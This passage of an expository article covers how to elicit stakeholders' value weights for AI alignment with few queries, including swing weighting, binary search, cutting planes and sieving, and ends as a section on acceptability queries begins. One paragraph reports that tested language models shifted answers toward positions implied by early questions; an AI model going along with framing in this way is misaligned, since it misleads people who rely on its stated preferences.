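# Eliciting stakeholders' value weights for AI alignment with few queries, and what misreporting changes

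## Value weights, stakeholders and the kinds of question

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave in accordance with what people want and value, but people rarely want exactly the same thing. A developer can make a medical chatbot safer by having it refuse more questions, which makes it less helpful, or more helpful by letting it read patient records, which reduces privacy. One way to describe disagreements over these tradeoffs is to give each party value weights, numbers that represent how much safety, helpfulness and privacy each matter to that party. Preference elicitation is the study of how to find these weights by asking questions, ideally only a few, since a hospital board or a regulator will not answer thousands.

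The parties are usually called stakeholders. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat them as the people an AI system will affect and whose preferences would ideally count in aligning it. A developer that cannot ask them all has to ask a sample or let them elect representatives. A stakeholder can also be a body with one official view, such as a safety team. Weights are a tool for balancing the conflicting demands that come from different groups' values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that includes this balancing.

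### The weighted sum

Suppose that each outcome $x$, say one version of the chatbot in use, has $d$ value scores $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Stakeholder $i$ has weights $w_i = (w_{i1}, \dots, w_{id})$, none of them negative, which sum to one. The stakeholder's overall score for the outcome is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_{i1}x_1 + w_{i2}x_2 + \dots + w_{id}x_d,$$

and the stakeholder prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $w_i \cdot x > w_i \cdot y$. Decision analysts, who used this formula for procurement and engineering long before anyone applied it to chatbots, call it the additive value model. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe it as the most commonly used model in their field.

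For example, a medical chatbot might have three stakeholders and two candidate deployments. Deployment A scores 0.9 on safety, 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.5 on privacy. Deployment B scores 0.5 on safety, 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on privacy.

| Stakeholder | Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Privacy weight | Overall score of A | Overall score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
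| Hospital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Regulator | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Simple average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Two of the three stakeholders prefer A, but the average weights favour B because the hospital's preference for B is much stronger than the others' preference for A. Comparing strengths this way assumes that a tenth of a point means the same for each stakeholder, which the convention of making everyone's weights sum to one does not prove. Both deployments score the same on privacy, so it does not affect the choice. A scores 0.4 higher on safety and B scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness, so a stakeholder prefers A exactly when its safety weight is more than 1.25 times its helpfulness weight.

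The formula assumes that a good score on one value can always make up for a bad score on another at a fixed rate, and that the rate at which a stakeholder trades any two values does not depend on the level of a third. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) calls the second assumption mutual preferential independence. A practical sign that it fails, according to the guide, is that the stakeholder will not state a preference and says "it depends" on some other criterion. The guide advises analysts to take that reluctance seriously and, if possible, redraw the list of criteria.

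### What a weight measures

Weights have meaning only once the worst and best scores are defined, so people who say that safety is more important to them than helpfulness have not yet given a meaningful weight. The Government Analysis Function gives an example in which stakeholders assign safety a very high weight because it sounds very important, although the best option is only slightly safer than the worst. According to its guide, weights elicited from the names of the criteria are invalid.

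The remedy is swing weighting, which goes as follows for the safety team.

1. Fix the worst and best level of each value.
2. Imagine a deployment at the worst level on everything. Ask which single value the team would most like to lift from worst to best. It picks safety, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. Ask for the other swings in proportion. The team gives helpfulness 60 and privacy 40.
4. Divide by the total of 200, which yields 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

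The procedure works because the overall score is a weighted sum. An imaginary deployment with the best safety and the worst of everything else has scores (1, 0, 0), so its overall score is just the safety weight. A stakeholder who rates such deployments is therefore stating weights up to a common factor. Health researchers run the exercise with patients. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, a study of glucose-monitoring devices, people with diabetes ranked seven swings and then gave each up to 100 points. They were told that 50 points meant half as important as the top-ranked improvement. Anyone who gave a lower-ranked swing more points than a higher-ranked one got a pop-up asking for confirmation. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* describes a variant in which respondents divide a fixed 100 points among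 the swings.

A chatbot example shows how much the range matters. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, imagine a cautious version that gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive version with rates of 0.9% and 3%. If these are the best and worst levels and scores are proportional to the rates, the safety swing covers 0.8 percentage points and the helpfulness swing covers 12. With weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, the safety team would accept 2.5 more percentage points of refusals to avoid 0.1 percentage points of harmful replies. If the developer then improves the permissive version until it gives harmful replies to only 0.5% of risky prompts, the safety range halves. The team would still accept the same trade-off, so the safety swing is now worth 50 points instead of 100. The team's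 weights become roughly 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so helpfulness now has the largest weight.

Weights can't be interpreted without their ranges. This is a nuisance for AI systems because new versions arrive often and each may widen or narrow the range. An analyst can either fix the scale in advance, independently of the versions on offer (the guide calls this a global scale), or recompute the weights whenever the set of versions changes.

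Trained people still get this wrong. Parnell and Trainor found that their students claimed to understand swing weights but went back to plain importance as soon as they met a measure they thought they understood. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, Fedyaeva and colleagues interviewed 25 Russian healthcare decision makers twice, a week apart, and the ranking of the criteria differed between direct rating on a ten-point scale and swing weighting. The direct ratings were not tied to any ranges, though the difference in rankings does not prove that the swing weights were better.

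### Three kinds of question

In a direct statement, the analyst asks the stakeholder for the weights themselves and can get a complete set in one session. Swing weighting is the careful form of this method. However, people do not give consistent numerical ratings when asked again. The Government Analysis Function considers rankings much more repeatable, so it recommends asking for the order first. For groups, Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each member spreads 100 points over the measures, the outliers explain their choices, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. The members then assign points within that order, and the analyst averages them.

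A comparison query asks which of two outcomes the stakeholder prefers. The stakeholder doesn't have to give any numbers, but each answer provides little information. For example, the safety team's choice of A over B shows only that its safety weight is more than 1.25 times its helpfulness weight. Each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it, so a well-chosen series of comparisons can approximate the true weights. The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of values and the accuracy wanted.

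In an acceptability query, the developer proposes one deployment and asks whether it meets the stakeholder's minimum standard. The proposal may be a mixture, which sends each request to one of several versions at random with fixed probabilities. In Teh and Goldberg's example, sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version gives 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals. A safety team that allows up to 0.5% harmful replies would accept this, and so would a customer who tolerates up to 10% refusals. Teh and Goldberg argue for this kind of query because stakeholders can accept or reject a concrete proposal even if a customer is unwilling to share test data, a regulator's requirement exists only as legal text, or a safety team keeps its thresholds confidential.

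Results about acceptability queries mostly do not concern value weights. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) give each stakeholder an unknown utility for every version on the menu and an unknown threshold $\tau_i$. The stakeholder accepts a mixture when its expected utility reaches the threshold. The weight model is the special case in which the utility of a version is $w_i \cdot x$. Even then, a stakeholder may reject a deployment either because it weighs the values differently or because its threshold is high. The answers also do not fix a unit of measurement. Teh and Goldberg point out that adding the same constant to a stakeholder's utilities and threshold, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no answer.

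Conitzer and colleagues propose that feedback should be natural to give, informative about preferences and values, and usable for aligning a system. Stating weights directly does not come naturally to people. A single comparison or acceptability answer is easy to give but provides the developer with at most one bit of information.

### What the answers are for

How many questions a developer must ask depends on what it wants to know, and results that look comparable often have different aims.

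A developer may want to learn the weights themselves, to within a stated error. This is the most demanding aim for a single stakeholder, but its results are the most reusable because known weights also apply to deployments not yet built.

Often the aim is only to choose a deployment, which may not require knowing every stakeholder's weights. If one deployment scores at least as well as another on every value and better on some, no stakeholder in this model can prefer the worse one, so no questions are needed. Choo and colleagues, who work with utilities, learn only as much about them as they need to find a mixture that every stakeholder accepts or prove that none exists. How much must be learned depends on the rule for choosing. One comparison per stakeholder is enough to determine whether A or B has a majority, but not which has the higher average score, because two of three stakeholders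 can prefer A while the average favours B.

A third aim is to learn how weights are distributed across a population too large to question closely. The developer has little interest in any one person's weights. If everyone in a population weighed the three values equally, their average weights would equal the average across the safety team, the hospital and the regulator. But everyone in that population would prefer B, whereas two of those three stakeholders prefer A. The developer therefore can't use the average in place of the distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats what sparse feedback can reveal about the distribution of preferences in a population as a separate topic.

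Weights can also be applied at different stages, such as training or deployment. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) observes that most social-choice work on alignment concerns training. Choosing which mixture of trained versions to deploy is a separate and narrower problem.

### Four ways for an answer to mislead

All of this assumes that the answers follow from the stakeholder's weights. If the safety team's weights favour A but it answers B, there are at least four possible explanations, which need different remedies.

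A stakeholder may make a random error when answering. The usual model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$, where $U$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 10$ and the overall scores above as utilities, the safety team picks A only 62% of the time, because its scores for the two deployments are nearly equal, while the hospital picks B 90% of the time. Under this model, errors are most common when the options are nearly equal, which is also when an error-free answer would be most informative. A cruder model flips each answer with the same probability, however close the options are. Teh and Goldberg extend their main guarantees to acceptability answers that are flipped independently at random. They call exact answers an idealised baseline for human reviewers, who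 may be unsure about cases near the boundary of what they find acceptable.

A stakeholder's preferences may have changed between answers. A hospital whose weights change from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) after a data breach answers truthfully both before and after, but an analyst who pools the answers will estimate weights the hospital never held.

The answers may also fit no single set of weights. Suppose the regulator prefers (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4, 0.8), giving up privacy for helpfulness when safety is high, but makes the opposite choice when safety is 0.2 in both options. The first answer requires the helpfulness weight to exceed the privacy weight, and the second requires the reverse. Both answers are deliberate, so the weighted sum is the wrong formula for this regulator, and more questions of the same kind will not help.

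A stakeholder may also misreport, giving a false answer on purpose to change the result. A safety team that expects the hospital to exaggerate may exaggerate too. Repeating a question helps somewhat with random error, since careless answers vary, but it doesn't help with consistent lying. A consistent liar's answers can look exactly like those of an honest stakeholder with different weights.

### Why not pool the answers?

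Most developers of language models do not elicit value weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Halpern and colleagues object that this treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared truth. When people really disagree, fitting one reward adds up their votes and settles the trade-offs between values without showing anyone how.

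They also identify the voting rule as Borda count. The standard reward model, called Bradley-Terry, sets the probability that $x$ beats $y$ to $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often each is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. In the chatbot example, two of three stakeholders prefer A, so A gets the higher reward. The reward does not show that the hospital dissented or how strongly.

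The ranking can also depend on which other candidates are included, which is unrelated to anyone's values. If we add two near-copies of B, each slightly worse than B on every value, all three stakeholders prefer B to its copies, and the safety team and the regulator still prefer A to B and both copies. A now wins two thirds of its comparisons with the other candidates and B wins seven ninths, so the pooled reward puts B first. Explicit weights avoid this problem because A's weighted score does not depend on the other candidates, provided the ranges stay fixed.

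Weights can also be inspected. A hospital can check whether 0.6 for helpfulness is what it meant, and an analyst can vary the disputed weights to see whether the choice changes. Parnell and Trainor report that it often does not. Weights can also be applied to far more options than anyone could compare by hand. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) elicited objectives and preferences from eleven stakeholders in the energy supply of a German university campus and used them to evaluate 691 possible systems, which form 238,395 pairs.

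### Whether weights capture values

The case against the weight model is more philosophical, and parts of it are hard to answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the ordering. They consider treating values such as helpfulness as features over which a utility function is defined, which is in substance the weight model, and they grant that there is much to be said for it. But they doubt that the features are simple enough to score. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action served that aim. If a developer's helpfulness score measures only how rarely the chatbot refuses, even perfectly elicited weights will be applied to the wrong quantity.

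Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a more fundamental objection, that a utility function assumes people can always trade one value against another. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without regarding them as equal, and the paper cites experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences. It also argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values in a given context. If they are right, an interview about value weights may partly create the weights it is meant to measure.

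They would replace preference matching with alignment to normative standards that suit a system's social role and that the stakeholders negotiate and agree on.

A developer can meet some of these objections within the model. It can set an absolute minimum on safety before any weighing starts, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for falling below it. It can also record a range of weights when a stakeholder has no exact ones. Suppose the regulator could say only that safety counts for between one and two times as much as helpfulness. Its choice between A and B would stay open, because the tipping point of 1.25 lies inside that range, but the developer would at least know that it was deciding without the regulator's guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing among a few versions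 of a chatbot with published error rates is plausibly such a task. Aligning a general assistant that will face situations nobody has scored is much less plausibly one, and using fixed weights there needs an argument that the elicitation methods do not supply.

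## Recovering one person's weights from comparisons

Three weights that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents someone who cares about only one value, and the centre represents someone who weighs safety, helpfulness and privacy equally. Before asking anything, the developer of the medical chatbot knows only that the safety team's weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ lie somewhere in this triangle. If the team prefers deployment A to deployment B, then under the weighted-sum model $0.4w_1 > 0.5w_2$. The points where $0.4w_1 = 0.5w_2$ form a straight line across the triangle, and the team's answer rules out every point on one side of it. With four values, the triangle becomes a pyramid and the line becomes a plane, but an answer still rules out everything on one side. The same holds in higher dimensions.

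How much an answer rules out depends on where the line runs. The line for A and B splits the triangle into parts with 4/9 and 5/9 of the area, so either answer removes about half. If the developer had instead asked whether the team prefers a full improvement in safety to a tenth of a full improvement in helpfulness, the line would cut off only 1/11 of the triangle, and nearly everyone would give the answer that removes this small piece. To ask few questions, a developer should therefore look for pairs whose line passes near the middle of the remaining region.

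### Sixteen questions for three weights

Suppose for now that the developer can ask about any outcome it can describe, including impossible ones. It can then find the team's most important value with two comparisons of equal gains. In each, as in swing weighting, the team chooses which of two values to improve from worst to best. It picks safety over helpfulness and then safety over privacy, so its weights lie in the third of the triangle where safety has the largest weight.

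The developer can now find the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the safety weight, $w_2/w_1$, which lies between 0 and 1. To do this, the developer asks the team to choose between a partial gain in safety and a full gain in helpfulness. The team chooses a safety gain of size $t$ exactly when $t$ is larger than the ratio, which for this team is 0.6. Each question sets $t$ to the midpoint of the range that could still contain the ratio.

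| Question | Safety gain offered | Team's choice | Ratio now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Helpfulness | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Safety | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Safety | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Helpfulness | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | Helpfulness | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Safety | 0.5938 and 0.6094 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | Safety | 0.5938 and 0.6016 |

After seven questions, the range is 1/128 wide. Seven more narrow privacy's ratio, whose true value is 0.4, to between 0.3984 and 0.4063. Including the two opening comparisons, the total is 16 questions. Converting the ratios back into weights puts safety between 0.498 and 0.502, helpfulness between 0.297 and 0.301, and privacy between 0.199 and 0.203.

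With $d$ values and $k$ halvings per ratio, the method takes $(d-1)(k+1)$ questions. Six values with $k = 7$ would take 40. At that precision, each extra value adds eight questions, while doubling the precision adds one question per ratio.

### The fewest questions that could work

No choice of questions can guarantee the same result with fewer than 16. The binary search places the team in one of 3 × 128 × 128 = 49,152 cells, because any of the three values could be the most important and each ratio could fall in any of 128 intervals. Leaving exact ties aside, 15 questions with two possible answers produce at most $2^{15}$ = 32,768 different sequences of answers. This limit also applies to adaptive methods, because the same answers so far always lead to the same next question. There are more cells than sequences, so at least two cells must produce the same sequence, and the method will name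 the wrong cell for at least one of them.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counting argument for any number of values. The distance $D$ between two weight vectors is the most that an outcome profile's overall score can change when one vector replaces the other. A profile is a list of value scores scaled to length one. The goal is to estimate the true weights to within a distance of $\varepsilon$.

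1. Choose a set $K$ of weight vectors, any two of which are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.
2. Each comparison has three possible answers (the first profile, the second, or a tie), so $Q$ questions produce at most $3^Q$ sequences.
3. If $3^Q$ is smaller than the number of vectors in $K$, two of them produce the same sequence, and the method returns the same estimate for both.
4. That estimate cannot be within $\varepsilon$ of both vectors, since they are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. So the method fails for one of them.

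The weights have $d-1$ degrees of freedom, so $K$ can contain at least $c(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ vectors for some constant $c$. It follows that

$$Q \ge (d-1)\log_3(1/\varepsilon) + \log_3 c,$$

which is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The argument also covers methods that choose questions at random, provided they never fail.

The paper treats $c$ as a constant, but it depends on $d$. When many weights have to sum to one, most of them are small and the vectors lie close together, so fewer fit into $K$. A volume comparison suggests that the bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/\sqrt{d}$. This condition is not a problem for a handful of values and a small error, but the result does not show that a rough estimate of hundreds of weights requires hundreds of questions.

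Binary search comes close to this limit. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that a questioner who chooses the pairs can estimate the weights efficiently. Zilberstein and colleagues call their algorithm attribute-wise binary search and say it needs on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ queries. This is within a constant factor of the lower bound when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/d$.

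### Cutting planes and sieving

Although binary search is nearly optimal, there are two reasons to use another method. First, people make mistakes, and binary search never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the safety team answers the first helpfulness question wrongly, the search ends just below 0.5 however carefully the team answers the other six. Second, the questions are strange, because people have little intuition about a chatbot with 59% of the possible safety, no helpfulness and no privacy.

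Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a method for real respondents. They study how donor hearts are allocated in the United States, and they ask people to compare the results of whole allocation policies instead of choosing which of two patients should get a heart. Each policy has six scores: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. The aim is to estimate one person's weights on these six scores, so the results concern value weights, as in the chatbot example.

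Their algorithm has two phases. The first is a cutting-plane method, which tracks the region of weights that fit the answers so far.

1. Start with all possible weights.
2. Find the region's analytic centre, the point at which the product of the margins by which it satisfies all the constraints is largest. At the start this is equal weights.
3. Construct two outcome profiles that someone with exactly those weights would find equally good. Make them differ along the direction in which the region seems to extend furthest.
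4. Ask which is better, cut away the other side (with a small allowance for error) and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the region is narrower than the permitted error.

For the chatbot, the first pair could be (0.68, 0.46, 0.57) and (0.46, 0.68, 0.57), which are tied under equal weights. The safety team picks the first. If the developer does not allow for error, the centre moves to about (0.59, 0.16, 0.25), and the next pair is tied at that point. Every question cuts through the middle of the region, and the profiles are moderate enough to imagine.

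If the answers stay within the allowance, the true weights are always inside the region, so the estimate must be good once the region is small in every direction. But nobody has proved how many questions that will take. A region can lose most of its area and still be long and thin, with two ends that represent quite different people, and the method can reportedly stall when high precision is required.

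The second phase, iterative sieving, does have a bound. Cohen-Addad and colleagues devised it in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) to find the best item in a large set using only comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues adapt it by rescaling the weights so that their squares sum to one, and considering only outcome profiles whose squared scores also sum to one. Among those profiles, a person's favourite has the same numbers as their rescaled weights. For the safety team, both are about (0.81, 0.49, 0.32). So the sieve can find the weights by finding the favourite profile, as follows.

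1. List enough candidate profiles that every possible favourite is close to one of them. With six values and an error of 0.05 the list runs to millions.
2. Draw a small random sample, of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ profiles.
3. Have the person sort the sample by answering comparisons.
4. Strike out every candidate that the resulting order proves to be no better than the winner of the sample.
5. Repeat with the survivors, keeping the winner in the next sample, until the list is short enough to search directly.

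Step 4 avoids most of the questions. A team that prefers (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.6, 0.3) must also prefer it to (0.5, 0.8, 0.3), which gives up three times as much safety for helpfulness at the same rate, so there is no need to ask about the second pair. A computer can check such implications for millions of candidates in seconds, and each round removes at least half the list on average.

The expected total is at most of order $d^2\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\log(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$. This upper bound does not match the lower bound, since it is roughly the lower bound squared times a further logarithmic factor. The sieve's advantage is that it has an upper bound, which the cutting planes lack.

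The combined algorithm asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions and stops if the region is small enough. Otherwise, it eliminates every candidate that could not beat the current best guess under any remaining weights, then starts the sieve from that guess. It keeps the sieve's guarantee, with the 30 questions added to the count. Errors in the answers weaken that guarantee, because an inference that combines many answers also combines their mistakes. The algorithm therefore limits how heavily one inference can depend on the answers. With the chosen limit, if each answer is off by at most $\delta$, a candidate that the sieve wrongly eliminates can beat the winner by at most $4\delta$ plus a small tolerance. However, the limit also means that the bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

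*Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* also covers people whose weights are whole numbers up to some limit, such as 5, 3 and 2. If the safety team has such weights and is exactly indifferent between 0.6 of the safety range and the whole helpfulness range, and between 0.4 of the safety range and the whole privacy range, those two ties fully determine the weights. An algorithm that collects such ties can rank all options using a number of comparisons polynomial in the number of weights and their upper limit. However, people rarely report exact ties. They say two options are too close to call, which covers a range of differences.

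### Forty questions each for 26 people

Zilberstein and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated people with six values, using 20 random weight vectors for each level of precision. Random questioning did not reach the required precision within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at high precision, and cutting planes needed up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer than either, and almost exactly as many as binary search. When the simulated people made mistakes, the combined algorithm ended with 30% less error in the weights than binary search, which the mistakes affected most.

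They then recruited people from academic communities. Twenty-six completed the questionnaire, more than half of whom held doctorates, and another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. At a target error of 0.05, the algorithm needed an average of 39.8 answers from each person who finished (range 17 to 74). Forty questions may be reasonable for a regulator or a hospital board with a duty to answer, but the dropout rate is a bad sign for surveys of the public.

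Each finisher also answered ten more random comparisons as a check. The estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". Agreement rises to 91.2% if misses are excused when the two overall scores differ by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, since a difference above 0.1 counts as large elsewhere in the study. The target error of 0.05 assumes that people answer almost exactly as a weighted sum would. A miss rate of one in four suggests that they do not, or that they make a fair number of slips, and ten questions per person are too few to tell which.

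Thirteen participants had written down reasons for some of their choices. Three language models received these explanations along with the earlier answers, and could in principle pick up thresholds or priorities that a weighted sum misses. For these participants, the weights predicted 82.3% of the check answers, and the best language-model set-up predicted 79.2%. This supports the linear model somewhat, but the gap is four answers out of 130.

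The average weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.12 or less for everything else. Individual weights varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for waiting-list survival. The weights apply to the study's ranges of 5 to 22 years for life years and 50% to 100% for survival. Over those ranges, one more life year per donor is worth about four percentage points of survival.

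An allocation policy was then trained to maximise the average weighted score. In simulations on 2019 data, it reached 95% of the score achievable with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. This result may not have needed forty questions per person. A simple policy that always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most life years reached 92%. With the average weights and the ranges above, about nine tenths of the new policy's improvement over the current one comes from life years. A few questions would have been enough to learn that life years matter most.

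### Comparing only realistic outcomes

All these methods use invented outcome profiles. In the heart study's sample question, one-year survival on the waiting list was 53.5% under one option and 67.4% under the other, while every policy the authors simulated gave a rate between 87.3% and 87.6%. The authors accept this gap because they want weights that remain usable when medicine and the available policies change. A hospital might still reasonably object to being asked to judge chatbots that nobody can build.

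If the developer may only ask about real versions, those versions limit which cuts it can make. With A and B alone there is one possible cut, and since they score the same on privacy, the developer learns nothing from it about the privacy weight. Mixtures of A and B do not help, because a mixture's scores are averages of the two versions' scores. Any two mixtures therefore differ by a multiple of the difference between A and B, and comparing them repeats the same question. To determine three weights this way, the developer needs at least four versions whose score profiles do not all lie in one plane.

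Ge and colleagues analyse the harder case in which the developer cannot choose the pairs and receives comparisons drawn at random from a source. If the answers contain no errors, the developer can learn to predict the person's choices on new pairs from the same source, and the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of values and the inverse of the permitted error rate. But in general the developer cannot recover the weights, even from perfect answers. For example, if every version in the source scores the same on privacy, the developer could predict every choice and still know nothing about the privacy weight until someone releases a version with better privacy.

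Ge and colleagues mention an exception, shown by Zhu and colleagues, in which weights can be recovered from random pairs if the pairs vary enough in every direction and people err as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The errors help because they are most common when two options are close in value, so the frequency of each answer shows how strongly people prefer one option, which perfectly reliable answers would not show.

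A developer with a fixed menu may not need any of this, because it only has to choose well from that menu. Sieving also works on a finite list of realistic outcomes, where it guarantees a nearly best outcome from the list but not accurate weights. An older approach, minimax regret, chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest given what the developer knows so far. Before any questions, a stakeholder could lose up to 0.5 points if the developer chooses A (when only helpfulness matters to them) and up to 0.4 if it chooses B (when only safety does), so the rule picks B, though one comparison is enough to settle which option is better for them. But as Zilberstein and colleagues point out, low regret on one menu is little evidence of low regret on the next, whereas accurate weights carry over.

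### Deciding with a set of weights

A developer can often stop asking questions long before the weights are precise. For example, after four of the safety team's 16 questions (the two opening comparisons and the first two about helpfulness), the ratio of the team's helpfulness weight to its safety weight is known to lie between 0.5 and 0.75. Deployment A is better whenever this ratio is below 0.8, so A is better under every set of weights that is still possible.

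*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for judging language model responses. The rule takes all weights that fit what the person has said (the admissible weights) and computes the smallest and largest possible differences in overall score between two responses. If both differences have the same sign, the rule selects the higher-scoring response. Otherwise it makes no decision.

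They tested the rule on MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. For each of 80 evaluators, they took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and used the overall preferences to narrow that person's weights. The evaluators had already given these answers, so questions could not be chosen based on previous responses. There were 180 answers, just over two per person. Sixteen were ties, which did not narrow the weights, and 14 evaluators supplied no usable information. For two evaluators, no weights fitted the answers, which a method that always returns an estimate would have concealed.

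The baseline was a rule that needs no weights and decides only when one response is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On 4,847 later comparisons, the admissible sets added 110 decisions, raising the share decided by 2.3 percentage points. The evaluator had a definite overall preference in 106 of these cases, and 16 of the decisions went against it. This is an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for the baseline. The added cases should be harder, since the baseline had already decided the easy ones, but about one error in seven is still high for a rule that decides only when all admissible weights agree.

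More answers did not help much either. One answer per evaluator added 62 decisions, a limit of four answers added 110, and a limit of eight added only 98. Raising the limit from four to eight also increased the number of evaluators whose answers no set of weights could fit from two to four. The method drops the elicited constraints for these evaluators, so one stray answer can undo all the decisions that a person's earlier answers made possible. Well-chosen questions would probably have done better, but this test cannot show by how much.

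The same paper suggests that accurate value scores can matter more than accurate weights. Replacing each evaluator's own scores on the three criteria with the average of the other evaluators' scores raised the error rate of the rule without weights from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. If people disagree that much about how helpful a response is, even a perfect estimate of someone's weight on helpfulness will often predict the wrong choice.

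### One number for aversion to inequality

Geometric search becomes very simple when only one number is unknown. Suppose a planner must choose between policies that harm several groups, and already knows how much weight each group should get. What remains open is how far to favour the groups that are worst off. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, describe this attitude with a power mean. If group $g$ suffers harm $s_g$ and has weight $w_g$, the total harm is

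$$M_p = \left(\sum_g w_g s_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average harm. As $p$ grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and in the limit only that group matters. The weights here belong to groups of people and the planner knows them in advance, so the unknown in this result is different from the value weights above.

The method estimates $p$ with comparison queries. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and the planner chooses between a policy that does harm 1 to one group and none to the other, and a policy that does harm 0.6 to both. The first has a total of $(1/2)^{1/p}$ and the second 0.6, so the planner chooses the first only if $p$ is below about 1.36. Changing 0.6 to another number moves this threshold, so a binary search can narrow down $p$.

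Becquey and colleagues measure error in the estimated exponent by the largest difference it could make to the total harm, because very large exponents are nearly indistinguishable in practice. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed agree up to a constant when the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is small. For many groups of equal weight and an exponent known to lie between $q$ and $p$, the number of questions is of order $\log(\log(p/q)/\varepsilon)$. In the two-group example, 12 questions are enough to estimate any exponent from 1 to infinity with an error of at most 0.0001.

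The method was tested on four language models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two versions of Llama), not on people. The search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25, but the estimated exponent depended on where the search started. In a disaster relief scenario, the estimates for all four models were close to $p = 1$ when the search began there, and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity. A possible explanation is that the models go along with the position the first questions seem to imply. Binary search always converges, even when the answers reflect no stable preference, so a quick result is not evidence that there was an exponent to find. Running the search from both ends is an easy way to check for a stable preference, and the models failed that check here.

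Often no one can question the planner, and the only evidence is past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) give the example of the health officials who opened and closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. They use benefits instead of harms and randomly drawn pairs of policies, and aim to predict the planner's further choices. With $d$ individuals whose weights are known, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like $\log d$. If the weights must also be learned, it grows like $d\log d$, so most of the comparisons are needed to learn how much each person counts.

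## Asking whether a proposed deployment is acceptable

A comparison shows which of two deployments a stakeholder prefers, but not whether either is good enough to release. Acceptability queries suit safety reviews and compliance checks, which Choo and colleagues point out often work as gates, where one failure is enough to block a deployment.

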